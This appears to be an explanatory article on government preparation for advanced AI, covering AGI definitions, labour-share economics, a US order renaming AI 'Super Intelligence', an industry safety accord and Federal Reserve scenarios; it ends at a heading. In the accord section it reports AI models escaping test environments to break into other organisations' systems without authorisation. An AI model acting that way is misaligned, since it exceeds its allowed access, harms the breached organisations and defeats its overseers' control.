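# How governments prepare society for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence

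## What governments mean by human-level and superhuman AI, and what they can adjust

Since 2025, several national leaders have said their countries must prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) that rivals or surpasses human intelligence. Preparing can mean retraining office workers, taxing the companies that profit from AI, or reserving certain decisions for people. Governments that describe the technology in similar terms have chosen quite different measures.

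Two statements from 2026 illustrate the range of government views. On 22 September the US president, Donald Trump, told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would now call AI "super intelligence". "We're gonna encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as transcribed in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

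The two men were somewhat closer than these lines suggest. In the same passage, Trump promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice and to have law enforcement "rein things in if we have to do that". Burnham said AI could transform healthcare and create good jobs. Trump's exact words should be treated with some caution. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported the same pledge to encourage the technology, but found no official transcript at the time and noted that news outlets' versions differ in places.

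### Where the line runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did much to spread this usage. These are working definitions that bind nobody, and the organisations that build or assess AI use different thresholds.

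OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead grades systems against skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. At the top level, superintelligence, the system outperforms everybody. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 near the bottom, as "emerging" AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts with the backing of some 30 governments, sets a more demanding standard than "competent" AGI, requiring AI to equal or surpass people on all, or almost all, cognitive tasks.

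Suppose a system drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software as well as the median professional, but needs someone to check on it every hour. It could count as competent AGI on the DeepMind ladder, because Morris and her colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability. It would not qualify under OpenAI's charter, because it is neither highly autonomous nor better than the people who do the same work. Under the *International AI Safety Report*, whether it qualified would depend on which tasks it still got wrong. The definitions also differ on physical work. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" on its face includes nursing and plumbing, while DeepMind's ladder covers non-physical tasks, which mostly excludes them.

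The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had privately agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profits. This definition makes more sense as a contract term than as a measure of intelligence, because two companies can check a profit figure but would probably never agree on whether a system matches human intelligence.

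Governments will face the same difficulty as soon as a law or a payment depends on the term "AGI". If a parliament promised every citizen a cheque "when AGI arrives", the payment date would depend on the definition, and under some definitions it might never come. The US executive branch has avoided the problem by no longer distinguishing levels of ability in its official name for AI. Since Trump's order of 29 September 2026, it has called all AI, however modest, Super Intelligence (SI), although Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. SI therefore refers to the whole technology, while "superintelligence", written as one word, refers to a level of ability that a system may or may not reach.

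### How a description carries a policy

A leader who describes AI is usually also arguing for something. Scholars of communication call this framing, and most start from Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (*Journal of Communication*, 1993). A speaker frames an issue by picking out some aspects of it and making them stand out, which promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman added that a single sentence may do more than one of these four things and that many sentences do none. What the speaker leaves out also affects how the audience understands the issue.

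Burnham does three of the four in his sentence about the tipping point. The problem is a moment after which people may no longer control AI. The cause is "systems that could build themselves without human control". This is called recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. He passes judgement with the word "dangerous". He gives the remedy in his next sentence, calling on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control.

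Trump's estimate of the technology was, if anything, higher. He told the UN that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (quoted without the capitals in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, Kovac, 2026). The problem he saw was that someone might hold the technology back. He blamed those who wanted international controls, which he had just called a "globalist scheme", and his remedy was to let AI grow. Believing that AI is enormously powerful therefore does not by itself determine a leader's policy, since two leaders can share that belief and disagree about what is under threat and from what.

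Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, was unimpressed by this style of argument. In an Associated Press report, Borenstein (2026), *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, he compared Trump with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had warned the same assembly about "killer robots". He said one man had treated the issue like a science-fiction film and the other had treated it as "a nonissue". Hoffmann wanted to hear which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control. Any leader's statement about AI can be tested by whether it includes such a mechanism. Psychology experiments have shown that wording alone can shift people's choices, but that isn't enough to show that a leader's wording changes what a government does.

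### How AI reaches work and income

In these passages, neither Trump nor Burnham presented job losses as the problem. Burnham mentioned jobs only as something AI could help create. But most of what a government can adjust concerns work and income.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treat production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. An insurance clerk, for example, might check claims against policies, write to customers and settle unusual cases. If software takes over the checking, the clerk loses that work, which economists call displacement. If the software drafts her letters so that she closes more claims in a day, they call it augmentation, because the software makes her more productive without replacing her. If the insurer then needs someone to review the claims the software refused, it has created a new task, which brings back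 human labour.

Augmentation is the easiest of these to observe. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their firm introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved roughly 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Whether such gains reduce employment depends on demand for the service. If customers bring no more problems than before, a firm whose agents each do 15 per cent more needs about 13 per cent fewer of them (1 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.87). If cheaper support leads the firm to offer much more of it, employment could hold steady or grow.

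David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. But that record comes from a period when each machine could do only a few things. If a machine can learn a new task as fast as a person can, employers may give it the new tasks too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models this possibility by having machines master tasks in order of complexity. In the model, wages can rise for a while and then collapse as machines approach the limit of how complex human work gets, but they can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks for people to move into. Much of the economic disagreement about AGI is over which of these cases is true, and data on earlier machines cannot settle it.

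Work can also earn a smaller share of national income without disappearing. This share is called the labour share, and the rest goes mainly to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and patents. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task tends to move from the worker to the machine's owner. If this happens on a large scale, the labour share can fall even while the economy grows.

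| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 130 |
| Labour share | 60% | 45% |
| Income from work | 60 | 58.5 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 71.5 |

The country is 30 per cent richer, but its workers as a group earn 2.5 per cent less. With a labour share of 45 per cent, national income would have to rise by about 33 per cent for them to earn as much as before. This example is severe. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income fell worldwide by about five percentage points over about three decades, a third of the fall assumed here.

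Totals and averages can also hide job losses. Suppose 100 people shared the original 60, and only 80 of them still have jobs afterwards. Average pay among those 80 has risen from 0.60 to about 0.73. A finance minister could truthfully report record output and record average pay, even though a fifth of the workforce earns nothing.

The same figures give the price of putting things right. Moving 1.5 from owners of capital to workers, about 2 per cent of capital's new income, would restore what workers earned before. Giving them 60 per cent of the larger total, the share they used to have, would take 19.5, or about 27 per cent of capital's income. A government that promises to "share the gains" of AI could mean either figure or anything between them. (The sums ignore existing taxes, as well as the shares that workers hold through their pension funds, which would soften the shift for those who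 have them.)

### Six kinds of adjustment

An adjustment here means a change in law, public spending or institutions intended to help society adapt to advanced AI. Governments have proposed six kinds of adjustment, though a single programme often combines several.

- The pace of adoption. A government can speed AI up with subsidies and public purchasing, or slow it down with licences, tests before release and rules that require human staff. Slowing down gives people time to retire or change trades, at the cost of some of the extra 30 in the example for as long as the delay lasts.
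- Training and schooling. This is the most popular remedy and a slow one. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, who compared about 200 evaluations of employment programmes in *What Works?* (2018), found average effects close to zero in the short run and larger ones two or three years after people had finished.
- Protection at work, such as notice periods, limits on dismissal, or subsidies for firms that cut hours instead of staff, as in Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme. These measures help people who have jobs. They do much less for a graduate whom nobody has hired yet.
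- Cash and tax. Unemployment insurance belongs here, and so does a basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every member of a population without a work requirement or means test. On the revenue side a government may tax or share excess profits, meaning profits above a level that it defines as normal.
- Public ownership of AI wealth. If the state or its citizens own part of the capital, some of the 71.5 reaches them as dividends. Alaska has done this with oil since 1982, when it began paying residents a yearly sum out of a public investment fund.
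- Human authority over AI: rules about which decisions a person must take, and who may stop a system. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Each of these adjustments depends on a particular future coming about. Training helps if AI mostly augments people, or if new tasks keep appearing for them. In Korinek and Suh's bad case, where machines eventually do everything, it prepares people for jobs that no employer needs to fill. Cash and public ownership would still work in that case, but only if the state can collect the income. That is difficult for countries that rent their AI from foreign companies, since part of the 71.5 would belong to shareholders abroad, whom the government may have trouble taxing. Human authority does little for wages, but it and a slower pace are the adjustments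 most directly relevant to the danger Burnham described.

### What leaders said before 2026

Governments discussed AI and jobs for years before they said much about AI that surpasses people. In December 2016, Barack Obama's White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. Obama's economists calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, against 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. They recommended investment in AI, better education and training, and more help for workers who lost out, including stronger unemployment insurance. They were planning for machines that take over particular tasks. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion report published two months earlier, had discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that long-term worries about them should have little impact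 on current policy. The next administration dropped even the concern about ordinary automation. In March 2017 Trump's first treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan is best known for its goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Officials also expected AI to change the structure of employment and called for retraining. The plan sets no target for AI that surpasses people in general ability. Its only references to exceeding human ability are narrow, such as listing machine perception beyond the range of human eyesight as a research topic.

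Heads of government began to address the subject in earnest with the summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. A week earlier, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". Trump adopted the phrase as a compliment nearly three years later. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a more guarded declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control, but they defined these models by comparison with other models, not with people. They said very little about jobs.

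By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had moved back to growth and employment. About 60 countries signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI and promised, among other things, to study its effects on labour markets. They did not mention AI beyond human ability. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that AI would never replace human beings. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, acknowledged that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans held the key to their common future. He also said that technology changes the nature of work but does not make it disappear.

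Nineteen months later, such reassurance was less common. Ahead of the UN meetings of September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures, warning that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it. The United States and China did not sign the appeal, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

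## The United States order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

Trump told the UN he wanted the new name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan, citing press accounts of the speech, reported that he wanted US documents, "and hopefully the world's", to adopt what he called a "much more accurate term". He also described the field as a race in which the United States was far ahead of China.

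Over the following days he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old name. They cast more than 50,000 votes, 65 per cent of them for "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 29 September, a week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An executive order is a president's instruction to the departments and agencies under him. It can't amend an act of Congress, and this one doesn't apply to companies, newspapers or state governments.

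### Which documents change

Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. Trump also declared, in a passage reproduced in Webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting.

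Acts of Congress keep the old wording. Agencies may also leave existing regulations, contracts, grants, earlier presidential orders and archived records unchanged. The Energy Department's guidance of 14 October confirmed that its staff need not update anything already published, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026). Federal documents will therefore contain both names for years.

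Trump's stated reason for the order is more modest than the name. He wrote that the most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and that they increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. In these passages, neither Trump nor the White House claims that machines now outthink people. Amplifying human ingenuity is augmentation, which ordinary software such as a good spreadsheet also provides to a small degree.

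### Why the old definition still governs

The order uses SI to mean what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Congress set that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in Title 15 of the United States Code. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. According to the fuller text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, such a system perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to formulate options.

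The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it plausibly covers both a spam filter that learns and the most capable model OpenAI sells. Both are now called SI in federal reports, although only the OpenAI model is relevant to people's fears or hopes about superintelligence.

The statute also decides what the government may fund or regulate. If an agency invites applications for "SI research" with money that Congress set aside for research on artificial intelligence, a laboratory's eligibility still depends on whether its project fits the statute's wording. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) writes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order changes federal terminology, but federal law will cover the same range of technologies until Congress amends the statutes.

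Trump has asked Congress to change the legal definition of AI. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit proposed legislation, with a deadline of Saturday 28 November. According to Dickey, a lawyer who specialises in data privacy and AI, the submission had to address a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to statutes that now refer to AI, and any further executive action that might be appropriate. Submitting the proposal has no legal effect. The old definition applies until both houses pass a new one and the president signs it.

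The new definition of "Super Intelligence" could cover everything that "artificial intelligence" covers, or only more capable systems. In the first case, Congress would be changing a label in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and other laws for no practical gain. In the second, the drafter would need a threshold, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others who have tried to set one disagree. Most of the software that agencies have started calling SI would then fall below the threshold and need another name.

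### The company accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord deals with the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It is more substantial than the order, though it runs to a single page of terms and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

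- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and for alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as its makers intend. It also makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
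- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company puts problems right.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

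The accord includes a mechanism of the kind that Hoffmann, the Chicago computer scientist, had asked for, but enforcement is weak. The chain of reports that Mascellino describes ends with the company's own board. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirement, so a firm that skipped the outside audit would break its commitment but not the law. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

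The signatories agreed to keep meeting to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei's description fits the text better, since the accord leaves room for legislation.

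### A national achievement that others might hold back

Trump describes AI as an American accomplishment. "This is unbelievable growth for our country and we have all of them," he said at the White House lunch for technology executives on 29 September. When AI is described this way, new controls on it look like an attack on the country's success.

Trump held this view before he changed the name. In June 2026, he wrote in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the United States leads in AI because of its industry's talent and "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The claim about regulation is weaker than the one about talent, because American companies already led the field under the previous administration, which Trump accuses of burdening them. Light regulation may have helped them since.

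Kratsios made the argument at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. According to Wiley Rein's summary, he presented further advances as an opportunity for economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. He accepted some oversight, pointing to American work on testing and evaluating models, coordinating cybersecurity, and giving law enforcement the tools to deal with harmful uses. The United States can tighten or drop these national measures without other countries' agreement.

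That position is coherent if the main dangers are crimes that a country can investigate within its own borders, but it is harder to defend if the danger is a system that its developers can't control, because the harm could start in one country and spread to others. American police powers wouldn't stop a laboratory in another country from building such a system. An international agreement might not stop it either, but Kratsios's objection, as Wiley Rein reports it, was about innovation rather than enforcement. Kratsios was also responsible for drafting the new legal definition, and Wiley Rein expects the themes of his speech to shape it.

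Trump's language hardened on 8 October, when he wrote that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY!" if they said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*). He named no penalty. The order gives him no power over companies or newspapers, and courts limit how far a president can press them over their vocabulary. On 27 October he nonetheless promised to remove the old term from relevant documents "and everything else", and urged the *Wall Street Journal* to switch. He set no date for the removal and did not explain how he would enforce it.

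Between those two posts, Trump said he wanted to keep the technology from becoming "too super", according to *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The phrase is translated from Russian, so Trump's own wording may have differed. If the report is accurate, Trump accepts that a system could become too capable. The order provides no way to tell when that has happened, because it uses the same name for all AI, from junk-mail filters to superhuman machines.

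### What workers and households would get

Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published in March. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Neither the order nor the accord addresses job losses. The order's directives cover wording and definitions, and the accord's controls cover the effects of models on computer systems and public safety.

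Nearly all of the administration's policies for workers and households are older than the name "Super Intelligence", and the main one is training. In April 2025 Trump signed an order to bring AI into schools and teacher training, and another that asked officials for a plan to reach more than a million new active apprentices a year. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, recommended rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs, a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on employment, and tax guidance that would let employers pay for AI courses without adding to their workers' taxable income.

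The plan assumed that AI would complement workers' labour rather than replace it, as Vance had told the Paris summit. It directed agencies to pay for retraining from existing discretionary funds and committed no new money. Two months before it appeared, the administration had asked Congress to merge the main federal job-training programmes into a single grant to the states and to cut their combined funding by about $1.6 billion. Asking for less money makes it difficult to present retraining as the answer to a technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", even though some of the old programmes were wasteful.

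Some evidence suggests that retraining displaced Americans can work. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offered training and income support to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some investigators approved more applications than others, and applicants could not choose their investigator, so he could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022. It would be an obvious model for helping workers displaced by AI, but Hyman's workers retrained for jobs that machines could not yet do.

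Of these policies, Trump Accounts come closest to giving people a stake in the wealth that AI creates. Congress created them in July 2025 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Parents, relatives and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, and the money goes into low-cost funds that track American shares. Generally, nobody can withdraw it before the year the child turns 18.

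If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, an account invested in shares gains from the shift. But at a return of 5 per cent a year above inflation, the Treasury's $1,000 grows to only about $2,400 in today's money after 18 years. A family that adds the maximum $5,000 every year ends up with more than $140,000. The accounts therefore help households that live on wages alone less than those that already have money to save.

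Timing is also a problem, because the oldest children who qualify for the deposit don't turn 18 until 2043. A 45-year-old insurance clerk who loses her job to software in 2027 can't draw on her daughter's account and doesn't get one of her own. The funds also hold only publicly listed companies. Basu reported in September that OpenAI was delaying its listing, and until it lists, the accounts can gain from its growth only indirectly, for example through its investor Microsoft.

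The federal government has acquired some AI-related wealth directly. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in already awarded grants. The same month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China, and in December Trump announced a 25 per cent share for a more powerful chip. Unlike Alaska's oil fund, these arrangements do not pay residents, so any benefit to households depends on how the government uses the money.

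None of these measures depends on a claim that machines will surpass people. The training orders are based on the assumption that people will still have jobs to train for. Congress designed Trump Accounts to encourage saving, and Trump justified the Intel stake mainly as industrial policy and a good deal for taxpayers. The White House lists "Trump Accounts for Children" under "Investments" on its website menu, next to the Trump Gold Card, a visa for wealthy foreigners. The accord, which is the measure most closely connected to very capable AI, offers workers nothing.

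### Objections to the name

The most common criticism is that the new name distracts from the lack of regulation. Lance Ulanoff makes it in the headline of his TechRadar article, *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence 'Super Intelligence'*, which continues "but his real message is that he doesn't want to regulate it". The June order supports Ulanoff's view that Trump doesn't want to regulate AI. It also suggests that the name had little influence on that policy, because Trump was already refusing regulation when he still called the technology AI.

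About a week before his UN speech, Trump had responded to the call for regulation. The heads of several large AI companies had just asked for slower development. He called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). He added that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president, but that safeguard would last only as long as the president's term. He is partly right about existing law, since fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tools people use. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and the companies' own accord is based on the view that someone has to check earlier, during training.

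Voters are closer to the critics on domestic regulation than on international control. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (Fox News, 2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters that the network commissioned in May. They largely agreed that AI needs regulation, but 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act alone, a gap well within the margin of error for a sample of that size. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. About half the electorate thus supports Trump's rejection of a global scheme. His view that a clever president is regulation enough looks much less popular, although the survey predates it and did not test it.

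The name also causes practical confusion. Dickey warns that organisations will have to manage two terms that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in others. A company that sells software to a federal agency may read "SI" in the invitation to bid but "AI" in state law and in its own contracts and compliance rules. Its lawyers then have to check each time whether the terms match. The government itself has used the new term inconsistently. The White House web page that carries the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), has appeared under a site menu with the entries "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov". The Justice Department left its staff to decide when to use the new term in court filings, telling them to do so "when appropriate".

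A more serious confusion is with superintelligence in the older sense, which some researchers think could end human life. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an opinion article by Jason Blazakis, argues that Trump has stepped into the dispute over whether superintelligence would bring utopia or catastrophe. The order's reasoning is too cautious to settle that dispute, but the order makes the subject harder to discuss, because an official who wants to warn that SI might become superintelligent now has to explain the difference between two nearly identical terms.

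The administration defends the new term as more accurate and, in Trump's phrase, "highly accepted". Elon Musk has said that his company's AI unit will become SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos told Fox News that he liked the new name because "artificial" is not very flattering. Their support shows some acceptance among people who build and sell the technology, but it does little to show that the term is accurate, because a flattering name for every kind of AI can't describe any of them well.

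The commentator Jiang Yuhao objects more simply that a new name does not increase productivity. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson's study worked faster because they had an AI assistant, and would have done so whatever their employer called it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used scenarios to explore how far such gains will spread and how they will affect employment.

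## The Federal Reserve's scenarios for growth and jobs

The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, described the scenarios in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, at the opening of a conference on AI, productivity and jobs. The Fed published the speech as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reissued it ten days later. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time* (2026), Warsh had used the term artificial intelligence, which he called "the 80-year-old name for the newest technology". By November he was calling it SI, in line with Trump's order. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that Warsh spent more time on the downsides in November than in earlier speeches.

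### Boom, displacement and disappointment

Fed staff build the scenarios with simplified models of the economy, in which they can vary the assumptions about AI. Warsh called the results illustrations, not forecasts. He said many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

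In the first scenario, AI raises productivity, and workers and owners of capital share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment, roughly the lowest unemployment it can sustain without pushing up inflation.

Growth is above average in the second scenario too, but AI displaces some workers instead of complementing them. According to the summary in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026), automation and labour-market frictions then push unemployment above the full-employment level.

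In the third scenario, AI disappoints after companies have invested heavily and share prices have climbed. Investors come to expect lower returns, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. The economy eventually recovers, "but without the productivity gains", as Warsh is quoted in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

Warsh called the rise in unemployment in the third scenario "more notable", which suggests he thinks more people could lose their jobs if AI fails than if it succeeds. That view is reasonable for the next few years. It would be much harder to defend for AI that can do most people's work, and none of the three scenarios describes such AI.

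The second comes closest. But frictions are things that delay a move between jobs, such as retraining or selling a house, so the word implies that another job exists. In Korinek and Suh's bad case, machines master every task, so there is no other job to move to. Frictions can still do lasting damage. Economists at the conference warned that white-collar workers may experience a "China shock", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The phrase comes from David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who found in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages and employment stayed low for at least a decade in American areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports.

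Accounts of the speech give no probability or unemployment rate for any scenario. The Fed was more specific in its 2025 stress test of large banks, when it asked what would happen to their capital if unemployment rose to 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third. A similar exercise for AI might estimate how long the states' unemployment funds would last if a fifth of office clerks lost their jobs within two years.

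A task force that Warsh set up to study AI's effects on the economy organized the conference. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. All three have direct financial ties to the AI industry, as the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) points out. This is a conflict of interest, but it has had little effect on policy so far. The Fed's own staff are building the scenarios, which have no policy measures or funding attached, and Warsh said at Jackson Hole that the task force's recommendations would not affect current decisions.

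### Interest rates and public budgets

Congress has given the Fed two goals, stable prices and maximum employment, and the Fed's main tool for both is the short-term interest rate. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but also hiring. Warsh said that wide adoption of AI had "important implications for monetary policy", but he didn't mention inflation or say what he would do with interest rates in any of the scenarios. The consequences for rates and public budgets therefore have to be inferred, partly from what Fed officials have said on other occasions.

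The officials disagree about how the good scenario, a surge in productivity from AI, would affect interest rates. In 2025 Warsh suggested that it could let the Fed keep rates lower than it otherwise would, according to Swissinfo's *Fed’s Williams Quips Economist Jobs Are Safe as AI Shift Unfolds*. If firms can make more with the same staff, customers can spend more without driving up prices. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said three days before Warsh's speech that permanently faster productivity growth would raise interest rates, because firms would want to invest more and their demand for funding would grow.

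Both effects are possible, at different times. OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026), a commentary from a think tank on central banking, notes that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman in the 1990s, held off raising rates in response to that decade's productivity boom but did not cut them. Higher productivity should also lift the neutral rate, the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Building data centres adds to demand before any of the gains arrive. In autumn 2026 it was raising the cost of chips, electricity and copper, and many members of the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted higher rates. Warsh had argued in July that the boom would probably raise prices over the following year without necessarily causing lasting inflation, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). Even if he is right, broad gains from AI probably wouldn't make borrowing cheap.

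Interest rates matter for the federal budget because the government's debt to the public is about as large as a year's national output. Each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs the government about 1 per cent of output a year. Federal revenue is roughly 17 per cent of output, so the economy would have to be about 6 per cent larger than otherwise to bring in that much more tax. The economy could well grow that much in the first scenario, but spending the extra revenue before it arrives would be risky.

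In the second scenario, the Fed would have a reason to cut interest rates because unemployment would be too high. Cheaper credit would raise demand for workers in general, but it would not retrain an insurance clerk as an electrician, and it would make it cheaper for her employer to finance the software that replaces her. The government would also spend more on unemployment benefits while collecting less tax on wages. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, which depend heavily on wages. If national income grew by 30 per cent while wages fell by 2.5 per cent, as in the example in the first section, a flat tax on wages would raise 2.5 per cent less. Income tax would recover part of the shortfall from shareholders, but usually at lower rates than on wages, and for capital gains only when they sell. In this scenario, more than in the others,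 public finances would depend on whether Congress changes the tax system.

The third scenario, an AI bust, is the most familiar. When the dot-com boom collapsed, the Fed cut its rate from 6.5 per cent to 1.75 per cent during 2001. It could respond to an AI bust in the same way if inflation was under control by then. Federal revenue also fell after the dot-com boom, from about 20 per cent of output in 2000 to about 16 per cent in 2004, partly because Congress cut taxes. An AI bust might be large. At a Senate hearing, Senator Raphael Warnock cited a Bloomberg analysis that put AI spending at about 8 per cent of US output. Warsh replied that capital markets would "dry up" for AI companies that disappointed investors, according to a transcript from Warnock's office. In August, Warsh estimated that AI probably accounted for more than half of the year's growth in business investment.

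### Why AI might differ from electricity

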